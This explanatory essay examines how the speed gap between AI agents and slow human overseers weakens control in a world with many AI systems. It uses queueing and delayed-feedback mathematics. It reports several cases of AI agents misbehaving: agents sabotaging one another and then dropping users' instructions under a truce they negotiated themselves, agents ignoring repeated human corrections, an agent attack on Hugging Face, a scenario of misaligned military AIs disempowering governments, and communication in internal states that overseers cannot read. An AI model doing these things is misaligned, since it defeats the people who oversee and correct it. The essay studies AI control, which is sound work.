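# Speed gaps between AI agents and human overseers, and the stability of a world with many AI systems

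## Many AI systems, their human overseers and the question of speed

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts on its surroundings. For example, a program that tries to book a flight, finds it full and turns to another airline is an agent, while one that answers a single question and stops is not. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that Australia's Gradient Institute prepared for the federal government, describes how an agent works in a loop. A language model plans the next step, the software around it turns the plan into an action such as a command or a payment, and the result goes back to the model as input for the next step. Unless someone has built in an approval step, the loop can run with no person present. An agent's overseer is the person or institution responsible for noticing and correcting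 what it does.

Organisations now run many agents at once, and those agents increasingly deal with agents that belong to others, such as customers or suppliers. When the owners are rivals, this raises an old question in political science about what happens when several powers coexist and none of them is in charge.

Scholars of international relations call the number of great powers polarity. The Munich Security Conference defines a unipolar system as having one great power, a bipolar system two, and a multipolar system more than two, usually at least four or five. Contributors to the EA Forum (2021), a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, note a looser usage in which any world with more than one centre of power is multipolar, and cite Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) for it. The looser sense suits AI better, since nobody knows how many leading systems there will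 be. A multipolar world, then, is one in which several AI systems or their owners hold comparable power and none can dictate to the rest. Each pole is an owner, such as a state or a company, together with the AI systems acting for it.

Many people find the prospect of a world with many AI systems reassuring. In *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, Naam (2026) contrasts it with a future in which the most trustworthy people build a single all-powerful AI and everyone depends on them to have built it well. In the plural future, safety comes partly from "the checks and balances of distributed capabilities". Naam argues that plural societies have historically been more resilient, and that the burden of proof is on anyone who thinks AI is different. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also argued against a single superintelligence on a podcast in autumn 2026, according to the newsletter writer Parekh (2026),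 in *AI*.

The hope that a world with many AI systems would be stable comes from balance-of-power theory. In *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, Deutsch and Singer (1964) reported that one of the most widely accepted ideas in their field was that wars become rarer and milder as a system moves from two powers towards many. In a footnote, they excluded radical changes in the quantity or effectiveness of weapons. Part of the current dispute is whether AI agents that act within seconds amount to such a change.

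### What a check needs

Checks and balances work only if someone notices an abuse of power, wants to oppose it, and can act before it becomes irreversible. Rivalry mostly provides the motive, since competitors and hostile neighbours usually have reason to object. It does much less to ensure that they can act in time. For example, a court order cannot save a building that was demolished the day before, however independent the judge and however angry the neighbours.

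*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the capacity, held by identifiable people and institutions, to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and interrupt the action "while intervention can still alter the outcome". It distinguishes technical control, where a system can in fact be stopped, from institutional control, where somebody has the information, authority, independence and time to decide to stop it. A working off switch gives little protection without such a person. The paper concludes that control over an irreversible decision exists only if people can prevent or constrain it beforehand.

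How much the speed gap matters depends on what the agents do. A reviewer can take a week to check a memo drafted by an agent and lose nothing. But *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) also considers emails to outsiders, financial transactions, changes to a live database and new code on a running system. It argues that reviewing these actions afterwards is not enough if an irreversible outcome would leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) says that when an agent acts irreversibly and asks afterwards, "the interaction is notification rather than control". According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), emergency remedies such as kill switches and rollbacks to an earlier state might not be effective against agents that work autonomously in unfamiliar situations or take consequential, irreversible actions.

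### Oversight delay and the speed gap

The time from an event to an effective human response is the oversight delay, D. It has four parts:

D = time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act

The four parts of D correspond to the stages in a well-known scheme from automation research. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work that people can hand to machines into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, so one part of D can shrink while the others stay the same. A bank's software may flag a suspicious transfer in milliseconds, but if the bank needs until Monday to find an official with the authority to freeze the account, faster flagging would barely reduce its D.

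The delay also depends on where in the process the overseer is involved. A person may approve a plan, confirm a transaction, watch a stream of activity, inspect the finished work or investigate an incident. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that each of these positions comes with different information and a different delay. When a person must approve an action in advance, the agent cannot take that action before the person has reviewed it, but it then has to work at the person's pace.

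How much a delay matters depends on how much the agents can do in the meantime. Agents interact in rounds, each consisting of one agent's message or move and another's response. If a round takes time τ and a human response takes effect after a delay D, the speed gap is D/τ, the number of rounds the agents can complete during the delay. An hour's delay hardly matters if the agents complete one round a day, but it allows 3,600 rounds if they complete one a second.

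In *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Eisen described a harmless case from 2011 in which two booksellers' programs priced new copies of the same out-of-print textbook. Once a day, one program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's. Some hours later, the other program raised its price to 1.270589 times the first's. Each daily round therefore raised both prices by about 27 per cent. When a researcher in Eisen's laboratory went to buy a copy, the cheaper one cost $1,730,045.91. Prices kept rising for about ten more rounds before one of the sellers noticed and cut the price to $106.23.

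Eisen noticed the spiral well before the sellers did and was amused by it, but only the sellers could change the prices, and they were not watching. The spiral did no harm, because hardly anyone would pay that much for a textbook and the seller could reset the price to a reasonable level in one step.

Suppose the two programs respond to each other every second while their managers read a weekly report, a speed gap of 604,800. Starting from the corrected prices, the same factors would raise the book's price past $23 million in 51 rounds, which take seven weeks at one round a day but less than a minute at one round a second. Little is lost while prices rise. But if each program undercuts the other by one per cent, an article priced at $100 will fall below $1 after 230 rounds, or just under four minutes. Buyers could then take all the stock that morning, before the report reaches the managers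 and they can correct the formula.

The difference between the two cases comes down to one comparison. Let N be the number of rounds after which nobody can undo the outcome. A human correction comes in time only if

D/τ < N

In the price war, N is at most a few hundred plus the number of rounds customers need to empty the shelves, while the speed gap is more than six hundred thousand. For the textbook, N had no practical limit, and a delay of weeks did no damage. A large speed gap is therefore dangerous only when the outcome quickly becomes fixed.

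### Stability among poles and human control

People who call a multipolar world safe may mean that the poles are stable or that humans are in control. The poles are stable if none overpowers the rest and disturbances die out instead of growing. Humans are in control if they can still correct, stop or replace the AI systems acting for them. In the classical balance of power the poles were governments, so a balance among the poles was a balance among people. Once AI systems carry out much of what the poles do, either condition can hold without the other.

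Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment that gives a small example of stability without human control. Researchers assigned three copies of a Claude model to translate the same software from Python, each into a different programming language. None knew at the start that the others existed, and they soon began to sabotage one another. In several runs with the model Mythos 5, however, the agents proposed and held a performance contest between the languages, and the losers handed over the codebase. This ended the conflict, but the losing agents abandoned their users' instructions under terms the agents had negotiated among themselves. These were copies of one model on a few shared machines, which is a very different situation from one involving rival states, and in many of the other truces the agents asked for a human to step in.

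Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, describes the same condition on the largest scale. If AI systems ran the American and Chinese militaries and both were severely misaligned, meaning that they pursued aims their makers did not intend, they might cooperate to disempower both governments. Peace between the two systems could then last indefinitely, with no human able to change its terms. Cotra offers this as a possibility and does not estimate how likely it is.

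The same essay also describes the reverse case. Even if misalignment were not an issue, Cotra argues, the leading AI company could gain unprecedented power. Its directors might keep a kind of human control, able to stop their systems at any moment, while every other pole had lost the means to resist the company. In a more familiar example, with no dominant company, two governments can each keep every weapon under their generals' firm command and still go to war.

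Evidence that rival AI systems settle into a balance therefore does not by itself show that people remain in charge of them. The balance could still fail even if every government had a reliable off switch.

### The chain of reasoning

The worry about speed is much older than AI agents. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), described it in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He granted that machines are in theory always open to human criticism, but added that the criticism may come long after it could matter. People may lose effective control "by the very slowness of our human actions." This can happen with a machine that is faster than its operator, even if it is no cleverer.

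Wiener thought an off switch was not enough, because an operator who cannot keep up with the machine may not know until too late when to turn it off. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he receives no signals about the position of his limbs. Wiener's example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt from unsaleable stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

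Wiener was writing mostly about one machine and its master. A multipolar world also has other people's machines, all responding to one another, and the courts, regulators, markets and treaties that people have used to keep rivals in order. In August 2026 Anthropic wrote that present institutions rest on "assumptions about the sufficiency of oversight at human speed". The company, which builds and sells agents, predicts that some institutions will combine people and AI, and that others will consist of agents alone where agents are faster or cheaper. Reid and colleagues make the narrower point that a failure in a system of agents already in use can spread faster than a person can intervene, and that procedures for passing problems up to a human become overloaded.

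Set out step by step, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. Agents that belong to different poles respond to one another very quickly.
2. Their overseers need far longer to notice, understand, decide and act.
3. Some outcomes become irreversible within the rounds that fit into that delay.
4. For those outcomes, a check that relies on people comes too late.
5. The presence of many rival AI systems is therefore not enough, by itself, to keep people safe.

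The argument could fail at several points. Agents may turn out slower in practice than their hardware allows, or their owners may make them wait for approval. Software can shorten D by taking over part of the noticing and understanding. How many outcomes become fixed within a few hundred rounds depends on what owners let their agents do, and a society that kept agents away from irreversible actions could tolerate a very large speed gap. The last step holds only if the checks rely on people. One pole's AI systems might notice and oppose another's without waiting for anyone, and a rule that people set in advance might halt both. Such checks could meet the deadline. They might also keep the poles level while the people behind each pole had less and less part in what their systems did.

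## How large the speed gap is and where the delay comes from

Researchers have measured parts of both the human delay, D, and the agents' round time, τ. Agents can be very fast or surprisingly slow, depending on how long they reason before answering. Most of the human delay comes from reading, waiting and getting authority to act, and very little from slow reflexes.

### How fast people take things in

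Overseers usually have to read to find out what agents are doing, and this takes longer than reacting. A person can press a button about a quarter of a second after a light comes on, which would be fast enough to keep up with most of the agents now in use if overseers only had to react.

Taylor surveyed 12,000 American students from first grade to college and found an average reading speed of 300 words a minute. *Does the mean adequately represent reading performance?* cites this figure and notes that people slow down when they want to memorise something. Other estimates range from 100 to 1,500 words a minute, depending on the test. In the experiments in *Perceptual and Cognitive Factors Imposing "Speed Limits" on Reading Rate* (Primativo, Spinelli and colleagues, 2016), people reached nearly 1,200 words a minute when they only had to decode words flashed on a screen, but slowed to 800 when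 there were more words than short-term memory could hold. For a reviewer who has to understand a text and act on it, 300 words a minute is a reasonable working figure.

Speech is no faster. CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* (2019) describes a study in which Coupé and colleagues recorded ten native speakers of each of 17 languages reading 15 short texts aloud. They multiplied the number of syllables per second by the information in each syllable, giving less weight to syllables that listeners could predict from the one before. Spanish speakers produce more syllables per second than Vietnamese speakers, but each syllable carries less information. All 17 languages conveyed roughly 39 bits per second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with both answers equally likely.

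Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put human behaviour in general at about 10 bits per second. Their main example is a skilled typist who copies 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

The estimates are similar for very different activities. A champion who inspects a Rubik's cube and then solves it blindfolded takes in about 12 bits per second, and a player of the video game StarCraft acts at about 10 bits per second. The estimates count only choices that affect the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) gives the example of a typist, who adds information by pressing a different key but not by pressing the same key harder.

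The figure of 10 bits per second is an order-of-magnitude estimate. Zheng and Meister's estimates range from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to as many as 50 for recognising objects. They put listening to English at 13, a third of Coupé's figure for speech, probably because their method accounts for much more context than the preceding syllable. They also estimate that the senses gather about a billion bits per second, a hundred million times more than a person can use. An overseer with six screens therefore receives more information than an overseer with one, but does not take in six times as much.

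### How fast agents write, and how they can avoid writing

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words and average about three quarters of an English word. In autumn 2026, most of the top models on Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, a comparison of more than 250 models, wrote between 50 and 140 tokens a second. That is 2,250 to 6,300 words a minute, or roughly seven to 21 times as fast as people read. The fastest model, Celeris-1, reached 1,581 tokens a second, so it can write in one minute what a person would need almost four hours to read.

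These speeds are for a single copy, and owners can run many copies at once. A hundred copies writing 90 tokens a second each would produce text as fast as 1,350 people could read it.

Agents may not need to write to each other. As a language model reads, it stores a set of numbers for each token in a key-value cache, which it uses to produce its answer. Normally one model writes out its conclusions token by token, and the other reads the text and builds its own cache. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to translate one model's cache into a form that another model can use directly. In one test, two small models working together on multiple-choice questions took an average of 1,596 milliseconds per answer when they communicated in text, including 1,312 for the first model to write out its analysis. Sharing a cache cut the total to 445 milliseconds. Across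 the team's experiments, cache sharing was on average 2.5 times as fast as text, and accuracy was about three to five per cent higher.

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) tested groups of agents that reasoned and communicated in internal states, so that only the last agent produced text. On nine sets of problems in mathematics, science, common sense and programming, these groups finished about four times faster than groups that exchanged text, and produced 71 to 84 per cent fewer output tokens. The paper also calculates that, under an assumption about how models represent ideas, internal states could carry 236 to 471 times as much information per step as text for three of the models, but this is a theoretical figure and not a measured speedup.

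Both teams used open models with at most 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which are small by current standards. Both methods also require access to the internals of every model involved, and rival owners have good reasons not to give each other that access. If the practice spreads, it will probably spread first among agents that belong to the same pole.

A fourfold speedup makes the speed gap four times larger. The loss of the text may matter more, because an overseer then can't read what the agents told one another. Reid and colleagues point out that even with ordinary text, the planning behind a decision is spread across several agents' contexts and handoffs, and no single log contains all of it.

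### Where agents lose time

Agents are slower than their writing speed suggests, because many leading models reason at length before they start to answer. The table shows how long several models took to deliver a 500-token answer, as measured by Artificial Analysis. It also gives their scores on the company's index of ability, on which the best model scored 60. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons. Each round takes two 500-token answers.

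| Model and effort setting | Ability score | One answer | One round (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celeris-1 | none listed | 0.9 seconds | 1.8 seconds |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, medium | 31 | 6.8 seconds | 14 seconds |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 52 | 18 seconds | 36 seconds |
| GPT-6 Astra, max | 57 | 356 seconds | 12 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 59 | 633 seconds | 21 minutes |

A person needs about 75 seconds to read 500 tokens. Someone watching two copies of Claude Opus 5.5 argue at the maximum setting could therefore read every message and still have time to think about it, but with two copies of GPT-6 Astra at the medium setting, they would fall behind at the second message. Astra takes 20 times as long at its maximum setting as at medium and scores five points higher, so an owner who wants a much faster agent can choose the medium setting and lose little ability.

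Agents also lose time when they use tools. An agent that clicks through a booking site has to wait for each page to load, as a person would. OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra needs roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, down from about 75 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

Agents in a group often wait for each other too. In one common arrangement that Zou and colleagues tested, work passes from a planner to a critic, then to a refiner and finally to a solver. If each takes 18 seconds, the answer arrives after 72 seconds. In another arrangement, specialists in code, mathematics and science work at the same time, but the agent that combines their answers must wait for the slowest.

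### Reviewers, queues and the human delay

When a reviewer falls behind, an organisation will usually hire another. This raises throughput, the number of items the team can handle per hour, but does not reduce latency, the time each judgement takes. If a person needs one minute to understand a payment request, ten people can clear ten requests in that minute, but each request still takes a minute. Splitting one request among several reviewers rarely helps, because they have to explain to each other what they have read. Zheng and Meister cite 160 words a minute as a comfortable pace for listeners, about half the speed of reading.

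In practice a request may take much longer than a minute, because it has to wait its turn. For a single reviewer, with requests that arrive at random and vary in length, the standard formula from queueing theory is

average time in system = 1/(service rate − arrival rate)

A request's time in the system includes both the wait and the review. Suppose the reviewer can handle 60 requests an hour. If agents send 50 an hour, the average time is 1/10 of an hour, or six minutes, of which five are waiting. At 58 an hour, the average is half an hour, so a 16 per cent increase in requests makes the delay five times longer. At 60 an hour, which equals the reviewer's capacity, the delay grows without limit, because requests come in bunches and the reviewer cannot make up the time spent idle between them.

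At 58 arrivals an hour, a second reviewer sharing the queue would cut the average time to a decision from 30 minutes to about 1.3. Adding more reviewers could save at most another 0.3 minutes, because each review would still take a minute on average. Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations set a maximum load per reviewer and track how long requests have been waiting. When the load exceeds the limit, the system should slow the agents, pause the less important ones or bring in more reviewers.

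The formula assumes that requests arrive independently, which is optimistic. If one fault sets off 600 alarms at nine in the morning, a single reviewer will be busy until seven in the evening and may not reach the most important alarm until the end.

Reconstructing what a large group of agents did takes longer still. OpenAI's agents exchanged about 70,000 messages in connection with their July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. At one minute per message, reading them all would take about 1,170 hours, or ten people reading around the clock for five days. This doesn't include time for cross-checking, which is harder when the messages are split between readers. If ten readers divide them at random, two messages that make sense only together have a one in ten chance of going to the same person. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days working at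 OpenAI for their inquiry into the incident, described in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. If all three had read for eight hours on each of those days, at one message per minute, they would have covered about one message in eight.

Faster reading would not remove the delays in deciding and acting. Reid and colleagues describe a case from mid-2025 in the AI Village, a project in which agents with their own computers work together and share a group chat. One agent, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts while organising an event. A second agent created an empty file with the list's name, and the others took the file as proof that the list was real. Four agents searched for it over four days. The people watching understood the mistake well before the search ended and repeatedly told the agents that the list did not exist, but the agents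 kept searching until a human stepped in to stop them.

Public authorities usually have longer delays than companies. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that regulators who monitor intermittently lack the tools to oversee agents and intervene in their actions. In the European Union, intervention could be delayed further because national authorities and the EU's AI Office divide enforcement between them. If an authority inspected a system every three months, a fault that began at a random moment would go unseen for six and a half weeks on average, and the authority would then still have to decide how to respond.

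Dividing these delays by the round times gives the speed gap for each combination.

| Human delay (D) | Celeris-1 | GPT-6 Astra, medium | Claude Opus 5.5, max |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute: one reviewer, no queue | 33 | 1.7 | 0.05 |
| 30 minutes: one reviewer near capacity | 1,000 | 50 | 1.4 |
| 5 days: ten people reading 70,000 messages | 240,000 | 12,000 | 340 |
| 6.5 weeks: inspection every three months | 2.2 million | 110,000 | 3,100 |

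These figures are illustrative, and they count only rounds of conversation, which are faster than rounds in which agents operate software. Still, the gap varies by a factor of about 700 with the choice of model and by about 65,000 with how human oversight is arranged. A company can therefore narrow the gap considerably without changing its agents, for example by keeping reviewers well below capacity and giving them the authority to stop an agent themselves.

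### When reviewers stop reviewing

The delays in the table assume that reviewers examine what they approve. Reid and colleagues use the term oversight saturation for what happens when agents produce more than people can examine. Reviewers begin to trust the system's output and stop forming their own views. Repeated requests tire them until they approve by reflex. Eventually they may lose the skills they would need to spot a mistake. Because the formal procedure continues, an organisation can be in this state long before any particular failure gets past review.

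The queue formula helps explain why managers may miss it. A reviewer who approves each request after five seconds has a service rate of 720 an hour instead of 60. At 58 arrivals an hour, the average time in the system drops from half an hour to about five seconds, so the bottleneck appears to be gone. But if the reviewer approves a harmful request, D for that request lasts until somebody else discovers the harm.

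Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the work of overseeing agents erodes the abilities it requires. They describe automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong, and approval fatigue, which sets in when an agent asks for permission so often that its user stops reading the requests closely.

Their evidence from AI agents comes mainly from programming. Experienced developers who supervise coding agents tend to assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests. They become "cognitively distant" from code they are supposed to review, and some struggle to fix even simple problems in it. Other developers have published accounts of how dull the work is. This is good evidence that people who oversee agents have these habits, but it doesn't measure what share of an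 agent's errors a tired reviewer misses.

A second group of studies looked at chatbots and other text generators. Users took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that an answer was accurate. Initial evidence also links writing essays with a language model to weaker brain connectivity. People in these studies judged or wrote single texts, which is easier than following a plan while an agent carries it out.

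The general theory predates AI agents. In 1983 Bainbridge described an irony of automation: the more a machine does, the less practice and awareness its operator has when it fails and the operator must take over. Research on automation bias and on operators losing track of an automated process also began with earlier machines. Reid and colleagues call the mechanisms behind oversight saturation well studied, but give no measurements of them in people who oversee AI agents.

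One reason to expect the older findings to carry over is that people have not changed. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent's user has to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan. This difference makes overseeing agents harder, but people may still be able to learn to do it. Software that searches and summarises agents' logs can also help reviewers understand them faster, though a wrong summary may mislead a reviewer who would have caught the problem in the log itself.

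Organisations can test their own reviewers by planting known errors among the requests and counting how many the reviewers catch, as Reid and colleagues and Mitchell and colleagues both propose. Reid and colleagues would compare the catch rate under a normal workload with the rate when reviewers have enough time, to measure how much the workload lowers it. Mitchell and colleagues would also watch for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. Without such tests, an organisation that records a one-minute review knows only how quickly its agents got permission and can't tell how quickly it would have stopped a mistake.

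## How delay makes a correction fail

An overseer can catch a mistake, choose the right remedy and still make things worse, because the situation has changed by the time the remedy takes effect. This can happen even when nothing irreversible is at stake. Thermostats, autopilots and similar devices adjust what they do in response to the results of their own actions. Engineers call this feedback, and they have worked out how much delay it can have and still work.

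### A shower with a long pipe

The standard example is a shower, which Peet (2018), in *Stability and Control of Functional Differential Equations*, uses to introduce the mathematics. A bather turns the hot-water knob faster the further the water is from a comfortable temperature. If the water responded at once, this would always work. But newly mixed water has to travel through the pipe, and until it arrives the bather goes on correcting an error that the knob has already fixed. In symbols,

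x′(t) = −k · x(t − D)

Here x(t) is the error at time t, in this case how many degrees too hot the water is at the shower head, and x′(t) is the rate at which the error changes. D is the delay. The strength of the correction, k, is the share of the observed error that the bather removes per unit of time, and the minus sign means that the correction pushes against the error. The error settles to zero only if

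k · D < π/2 ≈ 1.57

Suppose the water takes ten seconds to get through the pipe and is ten degrees too cold. A bather with k = 0.1 per second warms the mixture by one degree a second. When the first warmer water arrives, the knob is in the right position, but the bather still feels cold and keeps turning. The water becomes five degrees too hot, then about two degrees too cold, and eventually settles. A bather twice as impatient (k = 0.2) has already turned the knob ten degrees too far when the first warmer water arrives. The shower becomes 15 degrees too hot, then 21 degrees too cold, and each swing is larger than the last.

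Wang (2014), in *On the Instability and Critical Damping Conditions*, derives the limit with elementary mathematics. When k·D = π/2, or about 1.57, the error oscillates forever, with each cycle four times as long as the delay. The correction is a quarter of a cycle late, so it pushes hardest as the error passes through zero, when no push is needed. Wang also shows that the error dies away fastest when k·D is 1/e, or about 0.37. Between 0.37 and 1.57 the error still dies away, but *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* (2020) notes that it always overshoots zero.

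An overseer with a long delay therefore has to correct errors gently. With a delay of one day, an error settles fastest if the overseer removes it at a rate of 37 per cent a day, but it grows if the overseer tries to remove it at 160 per cent a day. Real delays vary, but according to *Distributed delays stabilize negative feedback loops* (2009), a correction that is stable with one fixed delay remains stable if parts of it arrive earlier and parts later, as long as the average delay is the same.

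### When the disturbance grows by itself

A cold shower does not get colder while the bather waits. A price spiral or a spreading software fault does get worse, which adds a term to the equation:

x′(t) = a · x(t) − k · x(t − D)

The growth rate, a, is the share by which the disturbance would increase per unit of time if nobody did anything. Even without a delay, k has to be larger than a, or the correction is too weak to stop the growth. For a given k, Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025), in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay*, give the delay at which the correction stops working:

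longest tolerable delay = arccos(a/k) / √(k² − a²)

where arccos is the inverse of the cosine, in radians. The result gets smaller as k increases. It is largest when k is barely above a, and even then it stays below 1/a. A proportional correction of any strength can therefore work only if

a · D < 1

This limit follows from a rough argument. Suppose k equals a, and the disturbance is rising slowly at speed v. The correction is based on the disturbance's size a time D ago, when it was smaller by v·D, so it falls short of cancelling the growth by a·v·D. If a·D is more than 1, this shortfall is larger than v, and the disturbance rises faster. A stronger correction would stop the rise but bring back the swings of the impatient bather, and once a·D reaches 1, no value of k avoids both.

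Take a disturbance that doubles every ten minutes. Its growth rate is ln(2)/10, or 0.069 per minute, so no proportional correction can tolerate a delay of more than about 14 minutes. Most tolerate much less:

| Strength of the correction (k) | Longest tolerable delay |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times the growth rate | 13.5 minutes |
| 1.5 times | 10.9 minutes |
| 2 times | 8.7 minutes |
| 5 times | 4.0 minutes |
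| 10 times | 2.1 minutes |

With a delay of 30 minutes, the disturbance doubles three times before anyone responds. If a fault has corrupted 100 customer accounts when the first report goes out, it will have corrupted 800 by the time a response planned for 100 takes effect. The next response will also be based on an old count.

More sophisticated corrections, such as ones that also account for whether the disturbance is speeding up, can tolerate somewhat longer delays. But *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation* (Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist, 2018) cites a proof that no fixed linear rule can handle every delay from zero to some limit above 2/a. In this example 2/a is 29 minutes, so a delay of 30 minutes is still too long.

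Even a correction that works magnifies small measurement errors. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, show that the worst-case magnification is at least e^(a·D), the factor by which an uncorrected disturbance grows during the delay. Their example is a person balancing a stick on one palm. A short stick falls faster than a long one, while the person's delay stays at about 0.3 seconds, so errors are magnified more and people who can balance a broom usually fail with a pencil. With Leong and Doyle's figures, the worst-case magnification is at least 2.6 for a stick 1.5 metres long and at least 20 for one of 15 centimetres.

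### Growth per round and the speed gap

If each round between agents takes time τ and multiplies a disturbance by a factor q, the growth rate is ln(q)/τ. The product a·D then depends on both the speed gap, D/τ, and the growth per round:

a · D = (D/τ) · ln(q)

A large speed gap does no harm by itself. If agents complete 3,600 rounds during an hour's delay but a disturbance grows by only 0.01 per cent a round, a·D is 0.36 and a gentle correction can work. The booksellers' pricing programs completed only one round a day, but each round raised the prices by 27 per cent. If an owner had tried to steer those prices with a five-day delay, a·D would have been 1.2, too high for any proportional correction. If each round shrinks a disturbance, ln(q) is negative and the disturbance dies out without human help, however fast the agents are.

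*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is similarly cautious about what it calls control lag, in which developers make consequential changes to an AI system faster than anyone can assess and respond to them. It notes that control lag does not prove that safeguards fail, because existing restrictions may already cover a change, and the size of the changes matters as well as their frequency. Owners can measure a speed gap with a clock, but to find the growth per round they must know how their agents respond to other people's agents, which may differ from one rival to the next.

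### Two poles that answer each other

The best-known equations for rivals who respond to each other come from Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who began to describe the causes of war mathematically while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. If x and y are the levels of arms of two poles, then

x′ = r·y − f·x + g

y′ = r·x − f·y + h

Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, explains that each side in the model arms in reaction to the other (r), slows down because its own arms are a burden (f, for fatigue), and has a constant grievance (g or h). Richardson let r and f differ between the two sides, but equal values keep the arithmetic simple. Without delays, the race settles if f is greater than r. Richardson wrote that the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Agents that respond to each other by rule, with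 no pause for anyone to think, may fit that description better than governments did.

The effect of a delay depends on where it falls. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, put the same delay on both the reaction and the fatigue. When the two sides are equal, their condition for stability reduces to

(f + r) · D < π/2

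The shower condition also applies to the lead that one side has over the other. Each side responds to what the lead was earlier, so the two sides take turns overshooting and falling behind. With f = 0.3 and r = 0.2 per year, the race settles if the delay is less than 3.1 years. If agents ran the same race with these rates per minute, the limit would be 3.1 minutes. Faria and Martynyuk show that Hill's 1978 analysis put the limit three times too high.

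If each side restrains itself immediately and only its reaction to the rival is late, the delay cannot destabilise the race. This follows from a theorem in *Stability and performance analysis of linear positive systems with delays* (2017) about systems in which every quantity stays positive and pushes the others upwards. *Implementable state feedback for two-gene regulatory networks* (2026) proves a related result for genes that regulate each other's activity. When the immediate damping is stronger than the delayed push, the system is stable at any delay, although the guaranteed recovery time grows in proportion to the delay.

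Fast agents with slow overseers are in the opposite position. They react to each other almost immediately, while the restraint comes late because it has to come from people:

x′(t) = r·y(t) − f·x(t − D) + g

Adding this to the matching equation for y gives an equation for the total activity of the two poles. Apart from the grievance terms, it is the earlier growth equation with the agents' reaction r in place of a and the humans' restraint f in place of k. The race can settle only if r·D is less than 1, however determined both owners are to hold back. If the agents' reactions alone would double the total every ten minutes, the owners' restraint must take effect in less than 14 minutes.

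Additional poles can make this harder. Smith notes that among three countries, each pair may be stable while the three together are not. With restraint f = 0.3 and reaction r = 0.2, two poles settle if there is no delay. With a third, each pole reacts to two rivals, and its combined reaction of 0.4 exceeds its restraint. In the ten-minute example, five poles would need to bring in restraint within 3.6 minutes, compared with 14 minutes for two. Both calculations assume that each pole reacts to every rival as strongly as it would to a single one. If poles instead divide a fixed amount of attention among their rivals, adding poles doesn't change the limit.

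The historical evidence for Richardson's equations is weak. Smith finds limited support for them in data on military spending. India and Pakistan fitted better than most pairs between 1962 and 1997, but the pattern seems to have ended around the time both became nuclear powers. *Arms Race Modeling* examined twelve pairs of countries that scholars commonly describe as arms race rivals, and found that in most pairs the two sides' spending was statistically independent. Governments often arm for domestic reasons. The equations are therefore a poor basis for forecasts, but they show how delay would affect rivals who did respond in proportion to one another.

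### Prediction, warning and natural limits

People rarely scald themselves in their own showers, because they know where the knob should be, set it there and wait. Engineers do something similar with a predictor. It takes the latest measurement, adds the effect of corrections already on their way, and calculates what the error will be when a new correction arrives. Kunisch and Rodrigues prove that with a perfect model, the system behaves as if there were no delay once the first correction has arrived. In principle, this works even when a·D is far above 1.

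Over a long delay, however, the model has to be very accurate. Suppose overseers believe that a disturbance doubles every ten minutes when it actually doubles every eight. With a delay of five minutes, their prediction is about 8 per cent too low. With a delay of 30 minutes, they expect eightfold growth and get more than thirteenfold, so the prediction is 41 per cent too low. Most predictor designs also assume that the delay is known exactly, according to *An LMI Condition for the Robustness of Constant-Delay Linear Predictor Feedback* (2019). Overseers also have to keep measuring. Kunisch and Rodrigues show that if overseers work out a whole series of corrections at the start and carry it out without measuring again, any initial error can keep growing.

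A pole's overseers may be able to model their own agents well, but the growth rate also depends on the rival's agents. The rival has reasons to hide how its agents work and may replace them overnight.

Advance warning is more dependable than prediction. *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures* (Nakahira, Liu and colleagues, 2019) treats a mountain biker's effective delay as the time needed to respond minus the time the obstacle was already in view. If rival owners required their agents to announce certain moves 20 minutes ahead, a human who takes 30 minutes to respond would have an effective delay of 10 minutes. That is short enough for a gentle correction to work on a disturbance that doubles every 10 minutes.

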